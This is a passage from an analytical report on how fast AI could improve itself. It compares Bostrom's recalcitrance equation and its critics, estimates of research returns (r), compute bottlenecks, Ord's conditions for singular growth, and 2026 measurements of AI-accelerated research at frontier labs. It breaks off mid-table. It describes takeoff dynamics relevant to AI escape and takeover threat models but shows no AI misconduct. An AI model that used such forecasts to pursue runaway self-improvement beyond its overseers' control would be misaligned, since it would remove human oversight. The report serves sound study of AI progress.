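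Brundage says Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between funding and progress, which somewhat overstates her result. She examined only one technology and said she hadn't investigated further. Funding may also take years to lead to research, or may mostly raise salaries.

An identity can still be useful, as the economists' version is, because it separates questions that people tend to confuse. It becomes a model when someone states in advance how R depends on I. Bostrom does this in the box for two recalcitrance curves and derives real consequences from them, but he posits the curves rather than estimating them. The closest he comes to an estimate is the 18-month doubling, which describes how chips and software improved under human effort, not how hard it is to improve a machine that has reached the human level.

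### Recalcitrance on three scales

Before anyone could estimate recalcitrance, they would have to choose a unit of intelligence, because recalcitrance depends on the scale just as the exponent m does. Suppose an AI's level doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, and that each year's effort equals the level at the start of that year. Recalcitrance is effort divided by gain. Now score the same machine in three ways, by its level, by the base-2 logarithm of its level, and by the square of its level:

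| Year | Effort | Recalcitrance, by level | Recalcitrance, by logarithm | Recalcitrance, by square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.042 |

The same machine's recalcitrance can be constant, double every year or halve every year, depending on the scale used to measure intelligence. Describing recalcitrance as "constant" or "slightly increasing" therefore means nothing until the scale is fixed.

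The scale also matters for the numerator, optimization power. When Bostrom sets O equal to I, he assumes that a machine with twice the intelligence supplies twice the design effort. That might be true on a scale built to measure how many standard researchers a machine can replace. It would be an odd assumption on a scale like IQ, since nobody thinks a person who scores 140 does twice the research of one who scores 70. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom says that someone who heard an AI had an IQ of 6,455 still wouldn't know what it could do.

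Bostrom's landmarks don't depend on the choice of scale. Whether a machine matches humanity's combined ability is the same on every scale, and so is the number of months between two such landmarks. His conclusion about the length of takeoff is therefore meaningful. But calculating that length from his equation requires a scale of intelligence, and the landmarks fix only a few points on one.

### Benthall on data and hardware

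Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way and gives no units for any of the three terms. He still considers the equation useful for making intuitions explicit, and uses it to build the missing case, in which effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence. The growth rate then approaches a constant, so intelligence grows linearly instead of exponentially.

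Bostrom mentions the possibility of rising recalcitrance several times, beginning with a remark about low-hanging fruit just after he introduces the equation, so Benthall is wrong to say that he doesn't. But Benthall's complaint does fit the box, which works through only constant and falling recalcitrance. Benthall also concludes a little too quickly that linear growth means no explosion and much less danger. Linear growth can be fast, as it would be if a machine gained the equivalent of a thousand researchers every week.

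His more original argument narrows the question from intelligence to prediction. Any machine that gets better at improving itself, he reasons, must get better at predicting what its changes will do, so if prediction is hard to improve, there will be no explosion. He pictures an ideal predictor that begins with some prior belief in each hypothesis and updates those beliefs on data by Bayes' rule. There are four ways to make it better:

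- It can calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better priors, but a prior is by definition whatever the machine believes before learning, so it has no intelligent way to choose a better one.
- It can get better data, which means interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that rewriting code soon reaches its limits, and that further progress depends on hardware and data. If these get harder to find as the machine improves, recalcitrance rises and the intelligence explosion stalls.

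The weakness of this argument is that it establishes a limit without establishing how far away it is. Recalcitrance becomes infinite once the calculation is perfect, but for any rich set of hypotheses a perfect Bayesian update takes an infeasible amount of computation, and real systems approximate it crudely. They might improve a millionfold before the limit matters. The argument about priors is also weaker than it seems, because a designer that has learned from data can build what it learned into its successor's starting point, which gives the successor an intelligently chosen prior.

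Benthall's point about data is stronger, since a machine can't deduce the results of an experiment that nobody has run. But Bostrom's takeoff includes buying computers and reading the internet, so Benthall's limits on what a machine can do by itself don't apply to much of the scenario.

### What the book claimed

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends the chapter against the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as a single, potentially infinite number. MIRI replies that the equations are a toy model. Bostrom writes that they are only illustrative, warns about physical limits, and notes that one could represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions. The argument could even be made without the word "intelligence", since Chalmers's version uses programming ability instead.

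On this reading, the fraction is a way to sort considerations. Someone who thinks takeoff will be slow has to say whether effort will fail to grow or difficulty will rise, and whether this applies to algorithms, content or hardware. This is useful because much of the earlier debate had mixed these questions together. Grace could state her objection precisely because Bostrom had separated them.

MIRI offers the analogy of a Sumerian merchant who, soon after the invention of writing, notices that good ideas lead to more good ideas and predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise at an accelerating rate. The merchant is right about something important, even though "knowledge" is a hopelessly coarse quantity. The analogy is a good one, but it only defends predicting the direction of change. The merchant had no way to tell whether the change would take fifty years or five thousand, and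 Bostrom's chapter is mainly about how long takeoff will last.

Bostrom hedges on that question. He calls the equation merely qualitative, says that the shape of the recalcitrance curve is "not yet well characterized", and describes economists' growth models as a source of useful concepts more than of reliable forecasts. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely, but that a slow one remains possible. Brundage found the book "highly tentative and caveated" and thought this appropriate for such a young field. Even so, Bostrom's judgment about which takeoff is more likely depends on the recalcitrance curve, whose shape he says is not well understood.

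### Bostrom in 2026

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch superintelligence, given that waiting means more deaths but launching too soon risks catastrophe. He models the launch as a single event, but notes that the real transition may be "a more continuous and distributed process" of advances, deployments and integration into the economy. This leaves more room for a gradual transition than the 2014 chapter did, though it is more about how AI enters the world than how fast its abilities grow.

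Bostrom returns to overhangs as a danger of bad policy. He warns that if governments pause AI development while chips and algorithms keep improving, the end of the pause could bring explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. This version avoids Grace's objection, since a ban would explain why anyone would leave such useful resources unused.

For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. That advice makes sense only if people can hold a finished system back for that long, which would be difficult in a takeoff lasting hours.

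He also describes how quickly safety research might progress once such a system exists. Researchers would make very rapid gains for weeks or months because they could study the system itself. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year, then be moderate for several years and very slow indefinitely after that. He had described emulations in much the same way in 2014, with recalcitrance falling sharply after the first success and rising as the easy improvements ran out. This time he assigns the phases explicit rates and calculates the consequences.

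## Growth models that turn the assumption into a parameter

Bostrom's equation leaves open how recalcitrance changes as a system improves. In 1995, Charles Jones published an equation that describes the same kind of change in research generally, which he used to explain economic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that several recent models of AI progress start from this equation. When AI systems take the place of human researchers in it, the assumption about returns becomes a number that people can try to estimate.

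### How research produces ideas

Applied to software, Jones's equation is

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × E^c

S is software efficiency, or how much useful work a program does with a given amount of computing power. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers.

The exponent c measures how much extra effort helps. If c is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If c is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves software by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, the group adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement keeps falling.

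Whenever b is above zero, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth. Jones argued that technology had grown exponentially anyway because better technology let the population grow, and the extra people found more ideas.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors checked this against data from particular industries. They found that research productivity had fallen, a result Thorstad cites along with their figures for computer chips. In an intelligence explosion, however, research effort would grow along with the software.

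### When AI supplies the effort

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers do, and the number of chips doesn't change. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E then rises in proportion to S, and in suitable units the two are equal:

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × S^c = S^(1+c−b)

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is S^(c−b). This rate rises as software improves if c is larger than b, that is, if r = c/b is above 1. The model is the feedback equation from the start of the report, with m = 1 + c − b.

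If b = 1 and c = 1.2, then r = 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. When the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 10.4 and the third 9.1, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 93 months. If c = 0.8 instead, then r = 0.8, and the doublings take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months and keep getting longer, though efficiency still grows without limit.

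The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If b is 0.5 and c is 0.6, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last. The infinite series of doublings then takes 15 years instead of eight.

The main advantage of r is that people can estimate it before any AI does research. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is about 1.6.

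Chips have an r of about 5 by this measure, since their capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. So ideas can get much harder to find even in a field where r is far above 1. But Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's group measured effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips adds only labor, and the r for labor alone is lower.

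### Estimates of r

The earliest of the main estimates for software, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), comes from chess programs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for Forethought, compared how fast software efficiency had doubled in several areas with how fast research inputs had grown. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, followed the same year with an estimate based on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, covered computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli lists these figures next to his own:

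| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

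Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. For reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, Ho and Whitfill's range is wider still, from 0.38 to 2.71.

The chess estimate is the only one with a central value below 1, and it may also rest on the best data. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, uses a value of about 0.4 for c, based on what Erdil's group found for the chess program Stockfish. *GATE* describes the Stockfish data as by far the best available. If c is 0.4 and r is 0.83, b is about 0.48, and each doubling takes only 6% longer than the last. If the first doubling took one year, ten would take 13 years instead of 10. A slowdown that mild would be hard to distinguish from steady progress.

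Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each field to measure research effort. This misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique inspired largely by computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate had been constant.

They tried a second method for language models, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual rates, computing power grew by about 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in their measure of effort, because it accounts for about that share of research spending. Effort then grew by 1.15, which makes r about 0.96. If they had counted only staff, r would have been about 1.3, so whether this estimate of r is above or below 1 depends on what counts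 as effort.

Tadepalli's estimate depends just as much on how he measures efficiency. Most earlier estimates use the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power each one uses. He therefore starts from the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That figure alone would give an r of about 1.36. Because it comes from a few models over a short period, he averages it with three estimates based on training, which brings r down to 1.07.

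Chan and colleagues calculate what the higher estimates would mean. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives c = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times as fast as it is today within about 17 months.

A value of 1.40 for c is odd, though. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while models of this kind usually assume c is at most 1. If c is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months, which would still be extraordinary. Chan and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends much more on r being well above 1 than on the exact value of c.

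### Whether experiments run out of chips

In the derivation above, research effort grows with the number of AI researchers even though the number of chips stays fixed. But AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. If a million of them have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, many may have nothing useful to do.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using 1% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 1. Above 1, companies can easily replace one input with the other, and economists call the inputs substitutes. Below 1, companies need both, and the inputs are complements. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

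When the elasticity is below 1, even an unlimited supply of researchers can speed up research only so much. If researchers and chips start out equally important, the limits are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible research on the same chips |
|---|---|
| 0 | no faster than now |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast |
| 0.67 | 4 times as fast |
| 0.83 | 32 times as fast |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times as fast |
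| 1 or more | no limit |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Growth could not become infinite, but a year of progress would still take only 12 days until ideas became much harder to find. If compute and researchers are complements, the speedup can therefore be anything from almost nothing to enormous.

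Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for explosive growth. If the elasticity is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's share of research must exceed 1. If the elasticity is below 1, b must be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But then a fixed group of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

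In the middle case, where labor accounts for a third of research, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and their estimate for computer vision falls from 1.26 to 0.42. Only the very top of the range for language models stays above 1.

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more computing power per employee. Computing power per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% fall in the price of chips relative to wages. An elasticity of 2.58 would make chips and researchers strong substitutes and remove the bottleneck.

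But the amount of computing power may be the wrong thing to count, because researchers who want to know whether an idea works in the largest models may need experiments nearly as large as those models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of such experiments a company could run. Because the largest models grew so quickly, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. People usually spend a larger share on something that is getting more expensive only when they have no good replacement for it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that cannot replace each other, like left and right shoes.

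So the same data suggest that the bottleneck is either absent or nearly total. The data are also weak, particularly for the second version. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. As a result, the number of large experiments per company never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate would be affected if the real fraction changed over the ten years, but not if it was constant at some value other than a third.

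Better software doesn't help much if experiments have to grow with the largest models. An algorithm that halves the cost of an experiment usually halves the cost of the final model too, so companies train a bigger final model and the number of full-size experiments stays the same. Automated researchers would need to learn more from small experiments. If they can reliably predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but experiments would limit progress less if AI systems kept getting better at such predictions.

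There is some evidence that small experiments miss the most valuable ideas. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that improve large models most tend to take the most computing power to find and test. They may also need large models to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they are ahead of the available computing power. In that case, an AI could make a great discovery that did no good until more chips were available.

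This would also make the estimates of r too high for a fixed number of chips. They come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on the extra hardware.

### Ord's two conditions for infinite growth

All these models treat improvement as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord returns instead to Good's picture, in which one machine designs the next. He asks what would have to be true for capability to reach infinity at a finite date, which he calls singular growth. Like Sandberg, he doesn't take the infinity literally.

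Ord first drops the assumption that growth follows a power of capability. He writes dA/dt = f(A), where A is capability and f can be any function. Growth eventually outpaces every exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. It is singular, meaning that capability becomes infinite in finite time, if the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite. This integral gives the total time because 1/f(A) is the time taken per unit of capability gained.

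If f(A) is a power of A, any exponent above 1 passes both tests. But if f(A) is A multiplied by its natural logarithm, growth passes the first and fails the second. Starting from A = 2, capability reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, about a million after three and about 30 quadrillion after four, but it never becomes infinite. Ord suggests this might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. He considers it a narrow possibility as long as improvement is continuous.

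It becomes the normal case when improvement comes in rounds. Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular only if it meets two conditions:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
- Capability rises without limit as the rounds continue.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In the first of two examples Ord gives, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but growth is not singular because the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity. In the second, the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01. These lengths add up to a finite total, so growth is singular.

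The examples also show that whether and when growth becomes infinite can matter little to people living through it, because it is almost no guide to how quickly a system will pass the levels they care about. Suppose the first round takes a year and A starts at 1. In the example that never becomes infinite, A has 620 digits after about two years, while in the one that does, A takes about 64 years to rise by 100.

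Ord doubts that rounds of improvement can keep shrinking toward zero in practice. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that manages its work, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research. Training new models and making better chips take much longer. He therefore expects AI to improve first at the pace set by human researchers, then to accelerate as machines shorten each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, he expects growth to settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off as capability nears some limit.

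In the earlier example with r = 1.2, suppose each round doubles efficiency, the first round takes 12 months, and no round can take less than three. The rounds get shorter for almost six years and then stay at three months. At month 93, when efficiency would have become infinite without the minimum, it has risen by a factor of about 130,000. Growth stays finite, but most people would probably still find it worrying.

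How long the fast phase lasts depends on how far away the limits are. Forethought guesses that software efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 powers of ten after AI fully automates AI research. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about one power of ten a year, which includes gains from more chips as well as better software. Forethought assumes this range in its simulations and treats every power of ten within it as equally likely.

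Ord also concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out singular growth by measuring returns over a limited period. The conditions concern the whole path of growth, and faster progress later can offset slow progress in one part. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of singular growth, but if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would stay finite forever. He still considers measurements of r evidence, but weaker evidence than they seem. He suggests that AI companies should also report how long each round of improvement takes.

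### Where the classic assumptions fall

The classic authors' assumptions can now go on the same scale as the estimates. The table sets c at 1, so that twice the effort brings twice the progress:

| Assumption | b | r |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chip designers, who double their speed every 18 months of their own time | 0 | infinite |
| Bostrom's falling recalcitrance, which halves with each doubling of intelligence | 0 | infinite |
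| Chip research, from the historical figures | 0.2 | 5 |
| Yudkowsky's "keyhole" for a gradual takeoff | 1 | 1 |
| Bostrom's constant recalcitrance | 1 | 1 |
| Recalcitrance that rises by 7% with each doubling | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Logarithmic returns, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle" | rises without limit | falls toward 0 |

The two most explosive cases, Yudkowsky's chip designers and Bostrom's boxed example, have the same exponents. Both assume that ideas don't get harder to find at all.

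Yudkowsky thought that a real AI was very unlikely to land in the keyhole, but Tadepalli's central estimate puts it roughly there. With c at 1, an r of 1.07 means that each doubling takes about 1.9 times as much research as the last, and the keyhole is at exactly 2. His range is 1.3 to 4.7 times, so the true value could easily be well to either side of the keyhole. Still, a gradual takeoff no longer looks like a coincidence that needs a special explanation.

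The curves that fit Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution had exponents between about 0.8 and 1.2, and this exponent equals r when c is 1. Neither that evidence nor the papers about language models have yet shown whether r is above or below 1.

Good replaced the researchers with machines, which makes E rise with S. He gave no values for b or c. Cunningham and colleagues quote his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and reply that diminishing returns or bottlenecks may prevent it.

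Chalmers's thesis fits Ord's version better because it is about generations. If every machine is 10% better than its predecessor, capability grows without limit, which meets the second condition. If the generations are equally long, growth is exponential, as it is when r = 1. Chalmers's extreme case, in which speed also doubles with each generation, meets the first condition too. Growth therefore becomes singular only because of his premise about faster hardware.

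These software models fix the number of chips and let better software produce more researchers, whereas Hanson's 1998 model mostly fixes the rate at which technology improves and lets a growing economy build more machines. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model that combines the software loop with an investment loop, in which more capable AI raises a company's revenue or the whole economy's output, and the money buys more chips. A chip shortage would then slow the software loop without necessarily stopping growth, though companies would have to wait for factories and power plants to be built.

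The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that the population growth rate over the last million years had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. This produces one smooth curve that heads toward infinity, whereas Hanson saw separate eras of steady growth with sudden jumps between them. The same history can support either Kremer's version, which looks more like the feedback equation with m = 2, or Hanson's, which looks like a series of exponentials with different speeds.

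### What the models still posit

Estimating r removes one assumption but relies on several others. The first is that b and c stay the same as research effort grows. Economists tested Jones's equation on inputs and outputs that grew by a few percent a year, but the software models apply it to a workforce that might grow a hundredfold within months or years. With infinitely many researchers, the equation gives infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't achieve this in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments and make some discoveries in order. They mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the quality of existing software limits how much a sudden increase in researchers can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

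The estimates are also based on human researchers, whose work may be a poor guide to what AI systems would do. *GATE*, for example, assumes that a 1% rise in spending on software research adds only 0.35% to research labor. In that model, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 32%, but doubling the budget would speed it up by only 10%. Copies of an AI researcher like the imaginary Ava might avoid much of that loss.

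A more basic problem is that most of these models describe more researchers instead of smarter ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli points out that the usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false, a gain in intelligence could be worth much more than the same percentage gain in numbers. But intelligence may also have grown more slowly than efficiency, which would make the return on producing it lower. Estimating r doesn't settle Yudkowsky and Hanson's argument about better minds and more minds.

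The derivation of r > 1 also assumes that AI has already automated all of AI research. Tadepalli relaxes this by letting AI take over a growing share of the tasks, but never all of them. To estimate how quickly this happens, he uses data from the evaluation group METR on the longest tasks that AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and the length AI can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and he attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to software.

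The resulting return on automation is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so automation is probably less of an obstacle than efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations reflect only the range of published evidence. They also leave out any shortage of chips for experiments or training.

Cunningham and colleagues relax the assumption differently. They ask how much each gain in AI capability has to raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. If software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, the threshold is 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9% per point. It relies on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them four times as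 productive, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so it may later reach the threshold.

That gain is close to what the classic authors meant by returns to intelligence, since it measures how much research improves when the AI doing it becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues say this is the part of the calculation for which they have almost no direct evidence.

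## Measured returns when AI systems do AI research

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of how much AI research speeds up when the AI doing it improves. AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to publish figures that come close to measuring this, but most of the figures show either how much of the research AI does or how much faster progress has become.

The return depends on both how much AI speeds up research and how much the AI had to improve to produce that speed-up. The share of the work AI does measures neither. Suppose AI does 90% of a laboratory's work, but people take as long as ever to decide which experiments to run. Progress may hardly speed up. In another laboratory, AI might do only 10% of the work but pick such good experiments that the pace of progress doubles. The return is high if one slightly better model was enough to cause that doubling, and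 much lower if it took ten generations of models.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so outsiders can't easily tell how generous the ratings were.

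In a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's trend and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection rests on only about six months of data, which is little support for a forecast this strong.

OpenAI measures use and success instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth by use more than $7,000. Until June, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.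 High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output, and a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

By OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, the median researcher was using $2,400 a day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for agents working without human help:

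| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures don't translate directly into a research speedup. If research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and people had to do the ones agents couldn't, one after another, a 46% success rate would make research 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail. They also spend time checking the results. On the other hand, agents can attempt work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. OpenAI expects the pace of progress to lag behind its measures of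 agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

### How much faster progress has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at the pace of progress. METR had access to internal data on training, benchmark scores and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

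METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

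With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. He adds that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change in pace.

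METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would then be 1.2, so AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't easily reduce the remaining uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in order to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and was free to state its overall conclusions about risk. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to the full data might not settle the matter.

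Anthropic's own estimates had been approaching the same figure. In April, it put the speedup "well short" of a sustained doubling. By August, it said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version of the August document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so the public wording made the speedup seem further from a doubling than it was.

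A new training method can speed up AI progress whether or not AI helped to invent it. Epoch AI found a clear speedup in several measures of AI capability that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the speedup might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

A combined trend can speed up even when none of its parts does. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The total revenue of the leading companies he charts grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing threefold or fourfold each year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. METR's figure avoids this problem because it covers only Anthropic, but mixing companies could distort an industry-wide figure in the same way.

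### Eight times the code and twice the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Comparing this with METR's doubling seems to give a quick estimate of returns. The eightfold increase is three doublings of code, which produced one doubling of the pace of progress. By this estimate, the return is a third, which would rule out an explosion.

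This calculation has several errors. The first is that its two figures use different baselines. The code figure compares 2026 with 2021 to 2024, while METR compares the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's personal analysis, reports that code per person was 2.5 times its 2021 to 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026. Measured from the last quarter of 2025, the eightfold increase is therefore 3.2-fold (8 ÷ 2.5).

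Code is also only one part of research. Kwa uses a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

C is code, N is everything else a researcher produces, such as plans and interpretations, and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

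The formula assumes that code and other work can partly replace each other, but Kwa's answer depends little on how easily they do so. It stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions. If substitution is hard, researchers who code faster shift their time to other work, so only an enormous speedup in coding could have produced eight times the code, and it would have freed a lot of time. A more modest speedup explains the same increase if substitution is easy, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding.

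The quality of the code matters more. In a trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same task, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate drops to roughly two under a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code. People also write programs they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive, though some colleagues disagree.

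Research speed also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is researcher productivity to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in productivity speeds up research by only 1.77 times. Computing power has been tripling every year, which by itself multiplies the input to research by about 1.6 each year.

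The same doubling of progress gives very different "returns" depending on what goes in the denominator:

| What someone counts as the input | Increase | Doublings of pace per doubling of input |
|---|---|---|
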